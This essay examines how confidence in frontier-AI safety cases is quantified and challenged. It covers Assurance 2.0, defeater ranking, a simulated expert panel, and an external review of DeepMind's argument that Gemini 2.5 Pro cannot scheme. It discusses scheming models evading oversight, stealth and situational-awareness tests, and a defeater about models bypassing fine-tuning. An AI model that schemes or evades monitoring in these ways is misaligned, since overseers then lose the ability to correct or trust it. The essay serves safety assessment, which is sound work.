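Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, published a criticism of quantified confidence in 2017. They altered the inventors' examples for 12 proposed methods and found that every method could produce implausible results. In one example, the safety of a system depended on engineers having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. They concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems.

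Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from relying on a calculation to detect a bad argument. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject a case with a nearly worthless hazard list before calculating anything. Even if they did calculate, the result would be close to zero, because the new method multiplies by confidence in the side-claim. This answers the example well, but another of the criticisms is harder to dismiss. When a rule averages 20 sub-claims, 19 strong ones can hide a weak one. A soundness check will catch a very weak claim, but one that only just passes will still have little effect on the average. Reviewers therefore need to look at the individual figures as well as the overall figure.

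Practitioners are also sceptical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with experience of real cases for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence. The positive respondent had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

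The extra work was another barrier. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) predicts that, for an argument with about 350 elements, this work would take an average of 14 hours with a Bayesian network, 26 with a Dempster-Shafer method and 13 with Certus, Diemert and Weber's own method, which lets users express belief in words. The paper's model calculates these times by assuming five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims, with software supplying default settings for most steps. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document, but too little to judge whether a company would give up revenue in an emergency.

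The main defence of the figures is that they are useful for comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values and use the figures mainly to decide where more work would help. In the fragment, raising the confidence provided by the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the total from 0.17 to 0.26, while perfect revision evidence would lift it only to 0.19. Work on detection therefore looks more valuable, even if nobody trusts the 0.17. This defence is weaker when comparing arguments with different structures, because the product rule favours whichever has fewer claims.

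A decision to release a model needs more than a comparison, however. Barrett and colleagues left open how confidence in an argument should combine with the risk it claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby give one answer:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Here P_ok is confidence in the argument, R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct, and R_not-ok is the risk without it. Suppose a developer claims that the annual chance of catastrophe is one in ten million, with 95 per cent confidence in the argument. Suppose also that reviewers would put the chance at one in 10,000 without the argument. The overall estimate is then about one in 200,000, or about 50 times the claimed risk. Halving the doubt about the argument would almost halve this estimate, while dividing the claimed risk by ten would barely change it.

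## How are doubts found and settled, and what happened on a real case?

The calculations above begin only after someone has found and dealt with the doubts about a safety case. The idea of earning confidence this way comes from eliminative argumentation, in which people list the reasons to doubt a claim and then try to remove them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied the idea, which goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, to software in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). In their view, a successful test matters only if it removes a particular reason for doubt. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) therefore defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

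Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a medical device whose keypad markings must be unambiguous. Experts have reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the device's logs contain no user errors. The researchers list six reasons this evidence might be misleading, such as the experts having reviewed an old design, and count four as eliminated. The remaining two are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users, and that they may not have used it in typical conditions. The resulting confidence is written as 4|6 ("four out of six"), which is a count of eliminated doubts and not a probability.

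Counting resolved doubts gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. Adding ten doubts with obvious answers would also inflate the count, from 4|6 to 14|16. Goodenough and colleagues largely avoid this inflation by looking mainly at the unresolved doubts, of which there would still be two. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks developers to record how serious each doubt is and why someone raised or dismissed it. A reviewer can then check the reasoning behind a dismissal.

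### One open doubt blocks the whole case

Assurance 2.0 treats open doubts more strictly than eliminative argumentation, where they only lower confidence in a claim. In Assurance 2.0, an open doubt leaves the claim and every claim above it unsupported, as *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains.

D2, for example, is the doubt about whether managers under commercial pressure would shut the AI down. It targets the side-claim that a test of the emergency protocol resembles a real emergency. While D2 is open, that side-claim is unsupported, and so is the claim that the developer will take the AI offline within a day. The seven-day limit then loses its support, as does the top-level claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even if all the other evidence is perfect.

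A claim counts as false only if investigators confirm a defeater that directly contradicts it. If they can neither confirm nor refute the defeater, the claims it affects stay unsupported rather than false.

If investigators confirmed D2, the developer could respond by giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues keep settled defeaters in the case as comments, so a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

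### Three rounds of challenge

*Assurance 2.0* compares the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in engineering. Barrett and colleagues are concerned about who does the searching. A team that wants to show its model is safe may, without meaning to, choose tests so difficult that the model's failure looks reassuring. They therefore propose three rounds:

1. The team that writes the case regularly attacks its own argument. In one exercise, members imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
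2. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who did not help to write the case, look for further defeaters.
3. Outsiders, such as government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, because a trial has a judge, whereas an AI developer may decide for itself whether its critics are right, and outside critics may see only what the developer has published.

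Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved thought the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. One anecdote can't show how often outside review succeeds.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether the original confidence figure already accounted for the defeater. If assessors had D1 in mind when they gave the evidence for one-day detection a confidence of 0.6, refuting D1 should raise that figure. If nobody had thought of D1, 0.6 became too high once someone raised D1, and refuting it mostly restores the original figure.

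### Which doubt to investigate first

The developer must settle every defeater in the end, but the order affects how soon it discovers a fatal one. Barrett and colleagues start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force wide changes to the argument or the system, because such changes can make work on smaller doubts useless. They rank the rest with a score:

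score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that investigators will confirm the doubt. Impact is the gain in confidence in the main claim if they refute it, and effort is a rating from 0 to 1. Each can have a weight, but Barrett and colleagues set all the weights to one in their example, which uses invented figures.

| | D1: attacks go undetected for weeks | D2: managers resist a shutdown |
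|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

D1 ranks first, but impact has almost no effect on the order. If both impacts were zero, D1 would still score 1.25 and D2 0.81. D2 would need an impact of about 0.46 to overtake D1, but complete confidence in the shutdown evidence would raise confidence in the seven-day claim by only about 0.04. Barrett and colleagues note the difference in scale and advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

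The formula also mixes two aims. A team that wants to find fatal problems early should start with the doubts it is most likely to confirm. A team that wants to raise confidence should multiply each doubt's impact by the chance of refuting it, because the gain comes only if the doubt is refuted. D1 still ranks first on that measure, at 0.02 (0.25 × 0.08) against 0.01 (0.35 × 0.03), and it also takes less effort.

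A more serious difficulty is that Barrett and colleagues move directly to the scoring formula because they judge that neither doubt threatens a reasoning step. That judgement is debatable for D2, because without the side-claim that D2 challenges, a successful test no longer shows that a real shutdown would be prompt. A team that saw D2 as a threat to the reasoning would investigate it first, whatever the scores.

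### A panel of simulated experts

A real ranking needs actual probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain in 2025 with a version of the Delphi method. In this method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The 50 experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

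They first tested the panel on 100 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all dating from after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. Calibration is only part of good forecasting, though. Someone who knows that 40 per cent of such questions end in "yes" could be perfectly calibrated by answering 40 per cent every time, without being able to tell which events are more likely.

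The panel then estimated how likely investigators would be to confirm each of eight defeaters in the original cyber template. It gave seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, and gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that models might scheme and so bypass fine-tuning. When Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, the results for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. They saw this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements can vary widely.

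Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy here because the panel consisted of fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, all trained on the same data. If that data led the model to overrate a risk, most of the panel would probably overrate it too. Giving one copy the role of an economist does not give it an economist's separate experience. The procedure also encouraged agreement by showing the copies each other's answers and giving the most weight to those whose estimates changed least. Ten repetitions measure how much the answers vary by chance, but they cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. The estimates would not have helped much with ranking either, since seven of them lay within 11 points of each other.

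AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. A panel of today's best models would deserve much more trust than the one in the experiment, especially if the models came from different developers and made different mistakes. But the panel's accuracy would still be harder to check on safety cases than on Metaculus questions, which eventually have an answer, because nobody may ever learn whether, for example, a company's managers would have obeyed an emergency protocol.

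### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro put the third round of challenge into practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes DeepMind's argument as having two branches. The first is that an AI with unintended goals would need both stealth equal to that of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of both.

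The six reviewers first read the case separately so that they would not all adopt the same view. They then divided the work of checking the logic, mapping how the model might cause harm, and weighing the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe.

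The reviewers first objected to the top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covers only harm from scheming, and only within the company. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

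The reviewers also disputed the reason for requiring such a high level of stealth. DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update came through a trusted channel, and ordinary controls failed to stop it even though nobody had hidden anything.

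The CrowdStrike case is a good counter-example to the claim as DeepMind worded it. It is less directly relevant to scheming, because CrowdStrike's staff were not trying to cause harm, and oversight that misses an accident might still catch a deliberate attempt. DeepMind could narrow the claim to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence that oversight reliably prevents such harm, and the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. The reviewers' other main example, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, cost more than $460 million, which is below their own financial threshold.

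### Moderate and weak evidence

The reviewers examined DeepMind's tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for narrow claims about the tests, for example that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the behaviours that the situational awareness tests measure. They found weak support for the wider claims that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

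Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests followed the same pattern, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. They therefore provide far less evidence than nine independent tests would. A model might also fail them because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. In real use, it might have a memory and other information that the tests did not provide. The five stealth tests had similar weaknesses, and only two substantially supported DeepMind's claim.

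The reviewers reported these judgements in words because they considered the probabilities too subjective to publish and many of the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine each test from several angles, but found that its outputs "were not directly useful". This counts against the more ambitious hopes for numerical confidence, particularly because Robin Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, was on the team.

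The reviewers never reached an overall level of confidence. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already identified. DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, so many open doubts leave the top-level claim unsupported, and a confidence figure would have had little meaning. These findings show that the case was incomplete, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

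### How fair was the review?

In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision to a document that may have been a research exercise. They could examine it closely only because DeepMind had published the argument, made its tests available and listed many of its own doubts. The reviewers praise this openness and say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

The reviewers also had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind may have some of the missing material internally, such as a fuller hazard analysis. There was only one round of review, so the published version does not show which defeaters DeepMind could have refuted.

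Bloomfield's involvement gave the team expert knowledge of Assurance 2.0, but it also means the review was not an independent test of the method. No second team reviewed the same safety case using a different method, so it is hard to tell how much the method contributed beyond what six capable people would have found by reading carefully. Many of the main concerns emerged in the first individual readings, before the structured work began.

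The reviewers say that with closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. That fits the advice to start with doubts that would force wide changes, since a new top-level claim could alter everything beneath it. They say the closest work to their own is the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They say their review differs because they had limited contact with the developer and also recommend how to conduct such reviews.

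### A customer tries to use the case

A company that builds products on someone else's model might hope to reuse the developer's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues explored this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), using RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played safety experts and decision-makers as RobotCorp considered using a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5.

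DeepMind's case was little help because it relied on oversight within Google, which a customer does not receive with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold the earlier reviewers had adopted. The team therefore limited the agent to product development and designed extra controls, such as monitoring the code it produced.

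The RobotCorp team listed 18 defeaters to the new case and settled only one, by replacing the part of the argument it applied to. One of the defeaters still open was that nobody had explained the 1-in-10,000 target in the top-level claim. The team judged the case too immature for a confidence assessment.

Because of the open doubts, RobotCorp's decision changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence that might justify deployment later. This is a sensible use of an unfinished safety case, because a wrong decision would cost money but not endanger people working alongside a robot. But the team had not compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, so RobotCorp's managers still lacked information they would need even for this smaller decision.
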